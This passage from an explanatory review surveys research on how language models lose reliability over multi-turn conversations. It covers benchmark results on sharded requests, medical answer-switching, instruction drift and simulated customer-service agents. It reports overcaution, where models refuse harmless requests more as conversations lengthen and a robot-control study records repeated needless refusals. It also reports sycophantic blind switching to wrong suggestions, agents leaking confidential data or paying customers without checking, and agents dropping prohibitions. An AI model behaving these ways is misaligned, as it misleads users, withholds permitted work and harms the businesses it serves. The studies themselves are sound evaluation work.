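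Unreliability rose by 47%. For some retrieval systems, much of the loss appeared when the researchers reworded the question, before any conversation took place. In other cases, the search found the right documents over several turns, but the model failed to combine the information in them. The retrieval system that did best on single questions also lost the most points in conversation. A company that chooses its search tool by single-question accuracy may overestimate how well the tool will work in a chat.

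### Repeating the request

If models struggle because requirements are scattered over several turns, repeating them should help. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways on the four right-or-wrong tasks. In one, a final user message restated every shard. In the other, every user message repeated all the earlier ones before adding something new.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
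| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concat | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Sharded, with a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Everything restated at each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final recap recovered about half of the loss. But a deployer doesn't know which turn will be the last, and the recap in this experiment also told the model that its earlier answers had been wrong. Restating everything at each turn is practical because software can do it without the customer noticing. This method recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o.

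GPT-4o scored 76.6 with the recap message and 90.9 with Concat, although both contain the same requirements. The main difference is that the recap left the old conversation, including the model's failed attempts, in the context window, which may explain the lower score.

Making the model less random did little to make sharded conversations more reliable. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions from 17.8 to 2.8, but in sharded conversations unreliability stayed at about 30 for both models, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Models are not perfectly repeatable at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. In the conference version, Laban and colleagues also report that a warning in the system prompt that the request would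 probably arrive in pieces raised scores by about 1%.

When a conversation has gone wrong, they advise the user to ask the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, and to start a new conversation with the result. The strong Concat scores support this, because Concat also gives the model a complete list of requirements in a fresh conversation. But the scores don't show that a model that is already lost will write a complete list. Salle and colleagues found that summaries of long sessions drop instructions, and a summary may also present the model's assumptions as the user's wishes. A user who reads the list before starting the new conversation can catch both errors, and a deployer could build that step into the product.

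### A mediator that rewrites the request

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept the finding but explain it differently. They regard an early guess as a sensible reply to a vague request, because developers train models to be helpful and to avoid evasive answers. They attribute the damage to the model misreading what the user says next. When Jay's friend ignores the answer "3 hours" and mentions the melting, the model may take the lack of an objection as approval.

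They tested three models on the four right-or-wrong tasks, putting the shards in a logical order so that a confusing sequence couldn't explain a drop in scores. GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% on full instructions to 48.5% on sharded ones. (The four task scores behind the first figure average 91.1%, but the difference is small compared with the drop.) GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6%, close to the 50.4% in the original experiment, so the order of the shards seems to matter little.

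Their remedy puts another model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. It works in three steps:

1. A model called the refiner studies a few past conversations that failed, each paired with a single-message version of the same task that succeeded. It writes a short list of rules for turning one into the other, such as taking facts only from the user and ignoring the assistant's speculation.
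2. The mediator reads these rules and the conversation so far, and writes one complete request in the user's voice.
3. The assistant receives only that request and answers it.

In the snowball case, the mediator should hand over something close to the original problem, including the melting but not the answer of 3 hours.

| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
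| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered 55% to 62% of the loss, more than restating everything at each turn did in the original experiment. Simpler ways of managing the history helped GPT-4o-mini much less. A plain summary of the conversation raised its score only from 53.6% to 54.7%, and made results worse on the database task. With Mem0, a memory tool that stores and retrieves facts about the user, it scored 56.5%.

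These gains rule out some explanations. The mediator gets all its facts about the current task from the transcript, so the transcript must have contained the information needed. The assistant succeeded with the rewritten request, which shows that it had the skill. If models were simply forgetting what users had told them, Mem0 should have helped more.

It is harder to tell whether the remaining problem is that the model misreads the user or that it sticks to its own earlier answers, because the mediator both clarifies the request and hides the assistant's old replies. The transcript edits by Li and colleagues offer limited evidence. Blanking the old replies lowered scores on the coding task, whereas the mediator raised them for all three models, by 7.7 to 29.7 points. Rewriting the request therefore seems to help in a way that removing the old replies does not.

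The paper's theoretical argument is weaker. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap because the conversation lacks the information needed to work out what the user means. In the snowball problem, that information is missing at the fourth turn but present by the fifth. By the end of every sharded conversation, the user has supplied every requirement, and models that receive the same shards in one message do almost as well as they do with the original.

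Training has closed most of the gap in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models in two stages. The first taught each model to wait or ask for missing details, and to answer once it had them. The second taught it to match, at the last turn of a sharded conversation, the answers it gave when all the shards came in one message. On maths problems, this recovered between 75% and 100% of the loss. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7% in sharded conversations, level with the 71.5% it scored before training when all the shards came in one message (Concat). The first stage alone raised it only to 55.6%, so it accounted for less than half of the gain.

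Chen and colleagues also tried four remedies that need no training, including an instruction to wait and a second model that controls when the assistant may answer. These had marginal or negative effects. Most deployers of frontier models can't retrain them in this way, so retraining is mainly a remedy for developers. A deployer can use a mediator today, but it adds a model call and can introduce errors, such as dropping a requirement before it reaches the assistant. The assistant's old replies can also mislead the mediator, as with the second model in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, so deployers should first test a mediator on their own conversations.

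### How artificial the simulated users are

Few people would give a chatbot the snowball problem in five messages with one fact each. The simulated user in the original experiment also doesn't object to wrong answers. A real customer who reads "3 hours" and knows about the melting would probably object, which would give the model a reason to drop its answer.

To test the complaint about one fact per message, Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with eight shards each and merged the shards into fewer, longer messages. Splitting an instruction into two messages raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49, and splitting it into eight raised it to 71. They conclude that any split makes a model less reliable and that the number of pieces matters little. That conclusion fits GPT-4o-mini, which did not get steadily worse beyond three messages, better than it fits GPT-4o. The conference version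 adds the caveat that instructions with eight shards are more complex than the usual three to five, so splitting a simple request into two messages may have a smaller effect.

Laban and colleagues answer the broader objection by arguing that real users are harder to work with than their simulated one, so they think their figures probably underestimate the trouble in real conversations. The simulated user states the goal at the start, stays on topic and always supplies every requirement by the end. Real users change their minds, misunderstand terms, give up or never mention something essential, and they may also press a wrong suggestion. The researchers also point out that the marking favours sharded conversations, since a model gets several attempts and only the best one counts.

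This reply is only partly convincing, because the simulation leaves out the help that real users give as well as many of the difficulties they create. Real users complain about wrong answers, repeat what matters, and sometimes start again unprompted. Their complaints may help less than one would hope, since the recap message told models that their answers were wrong and they still fell well short of Concat. Nobody has measured whether the missing help or the missing difficulties matter more, so the 39% could be too high or too low as an estimate of what happens in a product. The conference version calls the experiment a stress test, not a direct measurement of natural dialogue. It is valuable as a stress test because every model meets the same kind of user and a deployer can run it before and after a change.

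The loss also depends heavily on the task. In a seventh task, the model translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and the researchers found no drop because each new piece left the earlier translation intact. They expect trouble when the model has to write something new, the request has several requirements, and each requirement can change the whole answer. A furniture shop's customer who asks about delivery times and then about returns is asking two separate questions. The sharded tests are much closer to a customer asking for a sofa and then mentioning a narrow staircase, a budget and a dog, which all affect the same recommendation. A deployer can count conversations like this in its logs, and could use a short form to collect the requirements before the model recommends anything.

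## Tests of whether models keep their answers and instructions

In the sharding experiments, the model lacked part of the request until the last turn. Often, though, a model has a correct answer or a deployer's instructions early on and must keep to them while the customer asks "are you sure?", suggests something else or changes the subject. Researchers have tested both cases with users who are cooperative or at most mildly insistent.

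### Offering the answers one at a time

Multiple-choice medical questions are convenient for these tests because the right answer is known. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) used questions from US licensing exams (MedQA), Indian entrance exams (MedMCQA) and real cases published in the JAMA family of medical journals. They tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and 15 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

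Each model first answered with all the options in view. In the conversational version, it chose between the right answer and one wrong one. If it chose correctly, the next message offered another wrong option and asked whether it wanted to stick or switch. This continued until the model switched or the options ran out. The user never argued for an option. The score is

*C*_*T* = the share of questions on which the model chose the target answer at every turn up to *T*

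so a single switch counts as a failure.

Giving models a choice between two options instead of all of them raised accuracy on MedQA by an average of 33%. Most models nevertheless did worse when they were given these two-option choices in sequence than when they saw all the options at once. In a separate test, the researchers removed the right answer, so the model should have said "none of the above", which they call an abstention, and kept saying it.

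| Model | Right answer, MedQA: all at once → in sequence | Right answer, JAMA: all at once → in sequence | Abstention kept to the end, JAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 → 89.8 | 78.5 → 76.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 → 80.0 | 69.2 → 52.5 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4 → 70.8 | 61.3 → 60.2 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 → 56.3 | 67.2 → 37.8 | 25.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2 → 5.9 | 60.7 → 12.8 | 12.8 |
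| Average of all 17 | 57.4 → 41.0 | 52.5 → 38.9 | 19.8 |

Guo and colleagues report an average loss of up to 30 percentage points, reaching 65 points in certain models. Both figures should be interpreted cautiously.

The 65 comes from Qwen 3 32B. Two smaller Qwen 3 models finished within 0.1 points of its score on MedQA, while the smallest one tested, Qwen 3 4B, improved slightly. Three models of such different sizes are unlikely to reach the same score by reasoning about the medicine, so they were probably reacting to the format of the question. Excluding those three reduces the average loss on MedQA from 16.4 points to under 8.

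The 30 comes from the abstention test. In the published table, each model's all-at-once score on that test is identical, to the decimal, to its score on the test with right answers. This looks like a copying error, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The final scores, which don't depend on the all-at-once scores, are still poor. GPT-5.2 almost never gave up a right answer that it would have picked from the full list, yet on the JAMA cases it kept a correct "none of the above" to the end only half the time.

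*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) offers a more natural test by using real patients' questions and follow-ups. It reports that GPT-5's answers scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the third. Claude Haiku's score fell by 25 points over the same span. But follow-up questions may be harder, so the conversation itself may not explain all of the drop.

### Blind switching

A model may be right to abandon an abstention if the new suggestion is correct. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a two-turn test. After a model had answered "none of the above", the user suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. On the JAMA cases, Qwen 3 32B switched to the suggested answer 47.2% of the time whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers call blind switching.

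A small example shows why equal rates mean that the model is not judging the suggestion. Suppose patients propose 100 diagnoses of their own, of which 20 are right and 80 are wrong. Applying the switching rates from the JAMA cases gives:

| Model | Right suggestions accepted (of 20) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 80) | Share of accepted suggestions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 9 | 38 | 20% |
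| GPT-4o | 19 | 42 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 16 | 54% |

Before Qwen replied, a suggestion had a 20% chance of being right. After Qwen agreed with it, the chance was still 20%. A weighted coin would have done as well. In general,

odds after the model agrees = odds before × (switch rate for right suggestions / switch rate for wrong ones)

and when the two rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

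Guo and colleagues say that most models apart from GPT-5.2 tend towards blind switching, but GPT-4o accepted 94.4% of right suggestions and 53.0% of wrong ones, so its agreement carries some information, even though it agrees far too readily. Even GPT-5.2's agreement is weak evidence when most suggestions are wrong, as a worried patient's guesses may well be. GPT-5.2 did much better on the MedQA questions, where it accepted 93.1% of right suggestions and 4.2% of wrong ones. At those rates, about 85% of the suggestions it accepted from the same 100 patients would be right.

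The set-up probably exaggerates the problem, because it asked for only a letter and every message invited the model to change its answer. But it is also gentler than real use, because real users insist. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tested older models on users who kept disagreeing, and reported that a Llama model's accuracy fell from 29.33% to 5.11%.

### MultiChallenge

A customer's conversation involves more than defending one answer. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, built a benchmark around four abilities. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, give an example of each:

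| Ability | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | A user planning a children's film festival rules out films rated 15 or 18, and several turns later asks for historical films | 69 |
| Inference memory | A user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy while looking for a restaurant, then asks for dessert recipes | 113 |
| Version editing | A user changes a schedule several times, then asks to go back to the plan before one of the changes | 41 |
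| Self-coherence | The model has said to register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi, and the user then says that only choosing a book remains | 50 |

MultiChallenge's conversations average five turns and never exceed ten. The model under test writes only the last reply, and other models wrote the earlier ones. The test therefore measures how well a model continues an existing conversation, but it can't measure how a model's own mistakes build up over a long one.

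Such replies are difficult to grade. A judge model given the whole conversation agreed with experienced human raters only 36% of the time. Agreement rose to 93% after people wrote one yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts, that the judge could answer from the final reply alone. A deployer can use this method to check its own assistant's conversations automatically.

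In early 2026 Scale changed MultiChallenge's judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro and revised 54 of the 273 tasks to make them less ambiguous. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, report that agreement with human raters improved by more than 5 points. The best model then scored 65.67, and they wondered whether 66 was a soft ceiling for current methods. Scale Labs now lists higher scores for GPT 6.1 Sol (81.95), Gemini 4 Argon (78.70) and Muse Spark (75.52). Their margins of error of 4 to 5 points overlap, so their order is uncertain. The best score in the original paper was 41.4, but it isn't fully comparable because the judge and some tasks have changed.

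Progress has been uneven across the four abilities. In the March results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.96 on inference memory, while no model scored above 57.50 on version editing. For a company whose assistant redrafts contracts or itineraries, the version editing score is therefore more useful than the overall score. Scores also depend on the reasoning setting. On Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page, GPT-5.1 scored 63.41 with reasoning and 51.23 without, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.15 at its maximum reasoning setting and 56.02 with reasoning off.

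None of these scores estimates how often a model fails with ordinary customers. Scale kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed it, so the set consists of hard cases.

### Instructions that fade over many turns

A few polite turns do little harm to the instructions in a system prompt. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, put 300 invented but realistic company policies into system prompts. They compared a forbidden request made at once with the same kind of request made after two to four permitted ones. GPT-4o clearly broke the policy 0.2% of the time in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Only the small Llama 3.1 8B got worse, from 3.9% to 7.9%. (Deliberate attacks on the same policies were far more successful.)

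Models follow prohibitions less reliably as conversations get longer. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* covers 4,416 trials with 12 models from eight providers, at six conversation lengths. Compliance with "do not" rules fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with "do" rules stayed at 100%. The proposed explanation is that obeying a "do" rule, such as ending each reply with a reference number, leaves an example in the transcript for the model to copy, while obeying a "do not" rule leaves none. Pooled results can hide differences between models, so a deployer should test both kinds of rule on the model it uses.

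As an instruction loses its influence, the model seems to return to its default behaviour. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used system messages to assign fictional characters to seven models and ran each conversation for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually dropped their characters and came to resemble the same models with no character assigned, and they did so faster when the user was asking for practical help. No conversation came close to filling the context window, so the instruction was still in the model's input.

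Models also follow a user's standing instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns with 11 models, using instructions taken from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns. Between the first turn and the last, average accuracy fell by 26% with one instruction, by 38% with three given together, and by 63% with three given at intervals. Accuracy for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by up to 12% in the easier settings and 40% in the hardest. The model used as a judge made mistakes on about 6% of replies in a check, but a steady error rate would not produce a decline.

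Asking the assistant whether it remembers its rules is a poor check of whether it follows them. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) describes how a model can restate its constraints when asked and still break them.

Reminders work better, as they did with Serval's ledger. *Drift No More?* (2025) argues that drift usually settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. In one of its examples, a small Llama model exceeded a word limit on two turns and complied again as soon as a message restated the rules.

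Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with ADHD talking to a friend for 28 messages, and four judge models rated its behaviour on a clinical scale after every fourth message. Repeating the whole character description cut drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder cut it by 22% to 27%. A correction written for the specific behaviour that had changed cut drift by 87%, but this figure is probably optimistic because the model writing the corrections had access to the ratings used to calculate it. No method removed drift completely. Intervening only after drift appeared worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule, which is simpler to set up.

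### Caution that builds up

Some models refuse harmless requests more often as a conversation goes on. In the character experiments, this happened when the conversation was about the character, but not when it was about practical tasks. The requests included questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python script.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports a more severe case among models directing a humanoid robot. In one set of sessions, GPT-4o-mini refused an average of 40.2 times per session without checking any sensor. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resumed normal behaviour as soon as disconnected sensors came back, but once the battery ran low, they checked only the battery and skipped the camera and proximity sensors for up to 15 turns in a row. No model avoided both rule-breaking and excessive caution.

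Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on preventing a buildup of caution, for deployers whose agents ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. The guide recommends removing some lines from system prompts and from the notes and rules that agents carry with them. Such lines can accumulate if staff add a warning after every mishap and nobody deletes the old ones.

Another section recommends that deployers review instructions they wrote for earlier models, including Claude Fable 5.1, the immediate predecessor. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company did this for its own coding product and cut more than 80% of the system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Because those evaluations measure coding, they are no reason for a bank to delete its rule against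 recommending shares, and SPLX's results suggest that removing such rules can be harmful.

Anthropic advises deployers to edit the system prompt only for new conversations, because resuming a stored conversation with an altered prompt can cause an error on Claude Fable 5.2. To change a rule partway through a conversation, the deployer puts it in the newest turn. The rule probably also has the most effect there, since instructions fade as a conversation goes on.

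### Telling correction from capitulation

A model that never changed its answer would do very well on Guo and colleagues' main test, but it would also fail to correct real mistakes that customers point out. If the furniture shop's assistant wrongly gives 14 days for returns, it should correct itself when a customer points to the 30-day policy, but it should not accept a customer's false claim that the policy is 90 days.

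Several common measures don't distinguish between these cases. *C*_*T* measures only how long a model keeps the target answer. Turn of Flip, which Guo and colleagues discuss as an alternative, records when a model abandons its position but not whether it should have. MultiChallenge's self-coherence example has the same limitation because the user is wrong, so a model that never changes its answer would pass.

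The useful measures come in pairs. One pair is how often a model switches its answer to match a right suggestion and how often it switches to match a wrong one. Another, which Guo and colleagues credit to earlier work by Kim and colleagues, compares how often a model gives up a correct position with how often it gives up a wrong one. This second pair covers the shop's 14-day mistake. Guo and colleagues' own tests don't, because their models always start from a correct answer or a correct abstention.

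Two models can have nearly the same difference between how often they accept right and wrong suggestions, yet suit different uses. On MedQA, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 49.8% of right suggestions and 17.5% of wrong ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B accepted 69.9% and 37.4%. The difference is about 32 points for both, but Qwen accepted more suggestions of both kinds. A shop might prefer Qwen for questions about sofa fabrics and Llama for refunds, where each false claim the model accepts costs money.

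Models can accept a legitimate change. When simulated users in Canaverde and colleagues' study replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, although it then declined faster than before. The difficulty is judging whether a change is legitimate. If an assistant looks up the returns policy whenever a customer disputes it, it has a reason to accept a claim of 30 days and reject a claim of 90, however firmly the customer insists.

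## Simulated customers and business agents

An assistant that can issue refunds or change bookings has to find out what the customer wants, check the request against company rules and make the right change in a database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests all three. It comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and many later tests of business agents follow its design.

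### How a test conversation works

τ-bench has two settings, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The agent gets the company's policy as its system prompt, along with tools that read or change the database. A second model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop's rules force her to choose, because they allow one return or exchange per order.

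When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only correct final state. The agent succeeds if it has returned the bottle, changed nothing else, and told Mei both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. It can word its messages in any way. Marking is therefore fast and repeatable, and it doesn't depend on a judge model.

GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Of 36 failed shop conversations that were the agent's fault, the agent got a detail wrong in more than half, such as choosing the wrong lamp, and left part of the request undone in about a fifth.

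Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the system prompt. GPT-4o's score fell by only 4.4 points in the shop, which suggests that it mostly relied on common sense there. At the airline, where the baggage and fare rules are harder to guess, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A company with unusual rules should test those rules specifically, since an agent can do well on ordinary requests without following the written policy.

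### The chance that every run succeeds

To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed. If *c* out of *n* recorded runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure. A model's score is the average over all tasks.

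Suppose an agent handles the same refund correctly in 6 of 8 runs:

pass^1 = 6 / 8 = 75%

pass^4 = C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15 / 70 ≈ 21%

Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, but with so few runs that shortcut overestimates consistency on average.

Researchers who test coding models often report pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. This agent's pass@4 is 100%, because it failed only twice and any four runs must include a success. Pass@k makes sense for code, where a programmer can run automatic tests and keep the attempt that works. But a refund agent gets one attempt per customer, and a correct refund for one customer doesn't make up for a wrong refund to another.

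Pass^k also separates predictable failures, which a deployer can send to staff, from random ones. An agent that always completes the same three quarters of its tasks and never completes the rest has a pass^4 of 75%, while one that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs on every task has a pass^4 of 21%. GPT-4o was in between. Its pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%, but would have been about 2% if every task had had the same 61% chance of success.

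Measuring consistency can also change which model ranks higher. On CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 had a slightly higher average than Claude Opus 4.6 (68% against 67%) but a lower pass^3 (53% against 58%).

### Harder versions and current scores

In technical support, the customer often has to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a telecoms company whose simulated customers have their own phones. The agent can switch on roaming from its end, but it has to talk the customer through turning off airplane mode. GPT-4.1 completed 34% of these tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. When the agent controlled the phone itself, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and OpenAI's o4-mini 25 points higher. In that version the agent also received a written summary of the problem, so the gap reflects the difficulty of both diagnosing the problem and guiding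 the customer.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) made the rules harder to find. Its simulated bank has 698 documents, which the agent must search during the conversation. Some of the agent's tools are mentioned only there. The average task requires about 19 documents and 10 tool calls. The best pass^1 was 25.5%, and no model's pass^4 exceeded 13.4%. Giving the agent exactly the documents it needed raised the best pass^1 to 39.7%, so poor searching explains only part of the difficulty.

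Some of the failures would cost a real bank money. In one task, the system shows that a disputed payment is still under review, but the customer says that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking. Trusting the customer like this accounted for about 4% of failures. About 23% came from inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions, such as that a customer who asked about referral bonuses meant credit cards.

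Scores have risen quickly in all four settings:

| Setting | Early result | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | GPT-4o, 61.2% (2024) | Qwen3.5-397B, 88.9% |
| Airline | GPT-4o, 35.2% (2024) | GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, 87.3% |
| Telecoms | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 49% (2025) | JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2, 99.1% |
| Banking | GPT-5.2, 25.5% (March 2026) | Qwen3.8 Max, 51.3% |

The newer shop and airline scores come from *J-tau* (2026), for which Yano, Hirako and colleagues reran the English tasks while preparing a Japanese version. The telecoms and banking scores come from the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* and *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboards, run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Over the years, researchers have revised some tasks and changed the model that plays the customer, so the improvements are approximate.

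The telecoms test is saturated: the best models score too close to 100% for it to distinguish between them. The airline test is nearly saturated, because about a tenth of its tasks are faulty. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1% on the 41 airline tasks that Yano and colleagues didn't need to repair. The best score on the shop test's sound tasks is 90.0%, which leaves a little more room for improvement. The banking test is far from saturated. Its top three models score within a point of each other, which is less than the difference one of its 97 tasks makes, so their order isn't meaningful.

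### Salesforce's business tasks

Companies want to automate much more than returns and bookings. *CRMArena-Pro*, by Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues at Salesforce (2025), includes 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and price quotes. The tasks require four skills: querying a database and calculating, finding answers in text, carrying out a workflow such as routing a case, and checking a proposal against policy. The agents worked in Salesforce's customer-management software, filled with invented records for one company that sells to businesses and one that sells to consumers.

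The paper's main figures are 58% success when the agent gets the whole request at once and 35% when a simulated user reveals it over several turns. Both are Gemini 2.5 Pro's best scores, but they come from different companies. Its score fell from 54.1% to 35.1% at the company selling to businesses and from 58.3% to 30.0% at the one selling to consumers. On the consumer company's workflow tasks, its score fell from 90.0%, which looked high enough for automation, to 40.0%.

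Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini's failed conversations. The agent never got all the information it needed in nine of the 20, and the simulated user made a mistake in only one of the 20. Models that asked more questions generally did better. In the sharding experiments, by contrast, the simulated user always supplied every requirement by the end.

They also tested whether agents would refuse requests for confidential information, such as another customer's phone number, internal sales figures or unpublished pricing rules. With the ordinary system prompt, no model refused more than 2.9% of these requests. An explicit instruction to decline them raised the refusal rate to 34.2% for GPT-4o and 24.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the request came in a single message. In multi-turn conversations, the rates fell to 26.7% and 21.3%.

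These figures don't show how often confidential data leaked, because a judge model checked only whether the agent refused or indicated that the information was sensitive. An agent that searched for a phone number and didn't find it could therefore count as a failure. Still, the refusal rates are far too low for a company to rely on refusals alone. If an agent has no access to other customers' records, it can't disclose them even if it fails to refuse.

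The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on ordinary single-message customer tasks from 38.8% to 33.1%, though several other models lost little or nothing.

All these models are now old, and their scores are best treated as historical. On a newer business test, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), frontier models scored below 50% at diagnosing faults in complex computer systems. That test has no simulated customer, so it can't show whether the gap between single-turn and multi-turn success has narrowed.

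### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Business tasks combine many difficulties, so an agent might be inconsistent on them only because they are hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for inconsistency on questions that people find easy. These involve tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, sorting lists, and reversing strings of letters. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants each.

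The researchers, who work at Google, ran every question six times on each model. Their strictest measure is the chance that four runs of all four variants, 16 answers in total, are correct:

family pass^4 = the product, over the four variants, of C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where *c* is the number of correct answers to that variant out of six. Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right. The variant with the mistake scores C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5 / 15, and the other three score 1, so the family scores only 33%.

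| Model | Correct on one try | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but their family pass^4 averaged 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

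The models in this test had no system prompt or tools and answered one message at a time, so the results can't show whether an agent will keep to a refund policy for 20 turns. Mistakes in recognizing what a picture contains account for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters little to a company whose assistant handles only text. On the text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

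The scores don't estimate everyday error rates either, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model had failed it. People who tried the original question in each family got 90.8% right, below the best models' rate on a single try. The same people didn't answer the questions repeatedly, so there is no human pass^4 for comparison.

A deployer can use the same method on its own tasks by changing the names, order numbers or wording and running each variant several times. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one of the four variants, so a company that tested a single variant would often have missed the problem.

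### Simulated customers and real ones

A simulated customer can make an agent fail by forgetting its instructions or inventing details. Barres and colleagues had people read the transcripts of simulated conversations and mark the customer's mistakes:

| Setting | Conversations with any customer error | With an error that prevented success |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 40% | 12% |
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
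| Telecoms | 16% | 6% |

At those rates, even a perfect agent would have failed about one airline task in eight. The telecoms customers made fewer mistakes because their behaviour depended on the state of a simulated phone instead of on a long written description. A newer model also seems to play the customer better. Shi and colleagues checked 194 banking conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made an error serious enough to prevent success.

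As agents improve, errors by simulated customers cause a larger share of the failures. In the Japanese shop tasks, GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 runs. A judge model attributed 23 of these failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and 4 to the test itself. Excluding the 40 failures not attributed to the agent raises its success rate from 81.6% to 92.4%. The problem may be smaller in English, because the simulated customers probably followed their instructions less faithfully in Japanese.

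A simulated customer may follow its instructions perfectly and still not behave like a person. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users separately from the agent, but only on whether they follow their instructions. To measure realism, researchers have to compare simulated users with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more generously.

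Simulated customers can make an agent look better or worse than it does with real ones, so a deployer can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the shop tasks. The simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Simulated customers are still useful for quickly comparing two versions of an agent, but a company needs a trial with its own customers to find out how well the agent will serve them.

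### Faulty answer keys and missed rule-breaking

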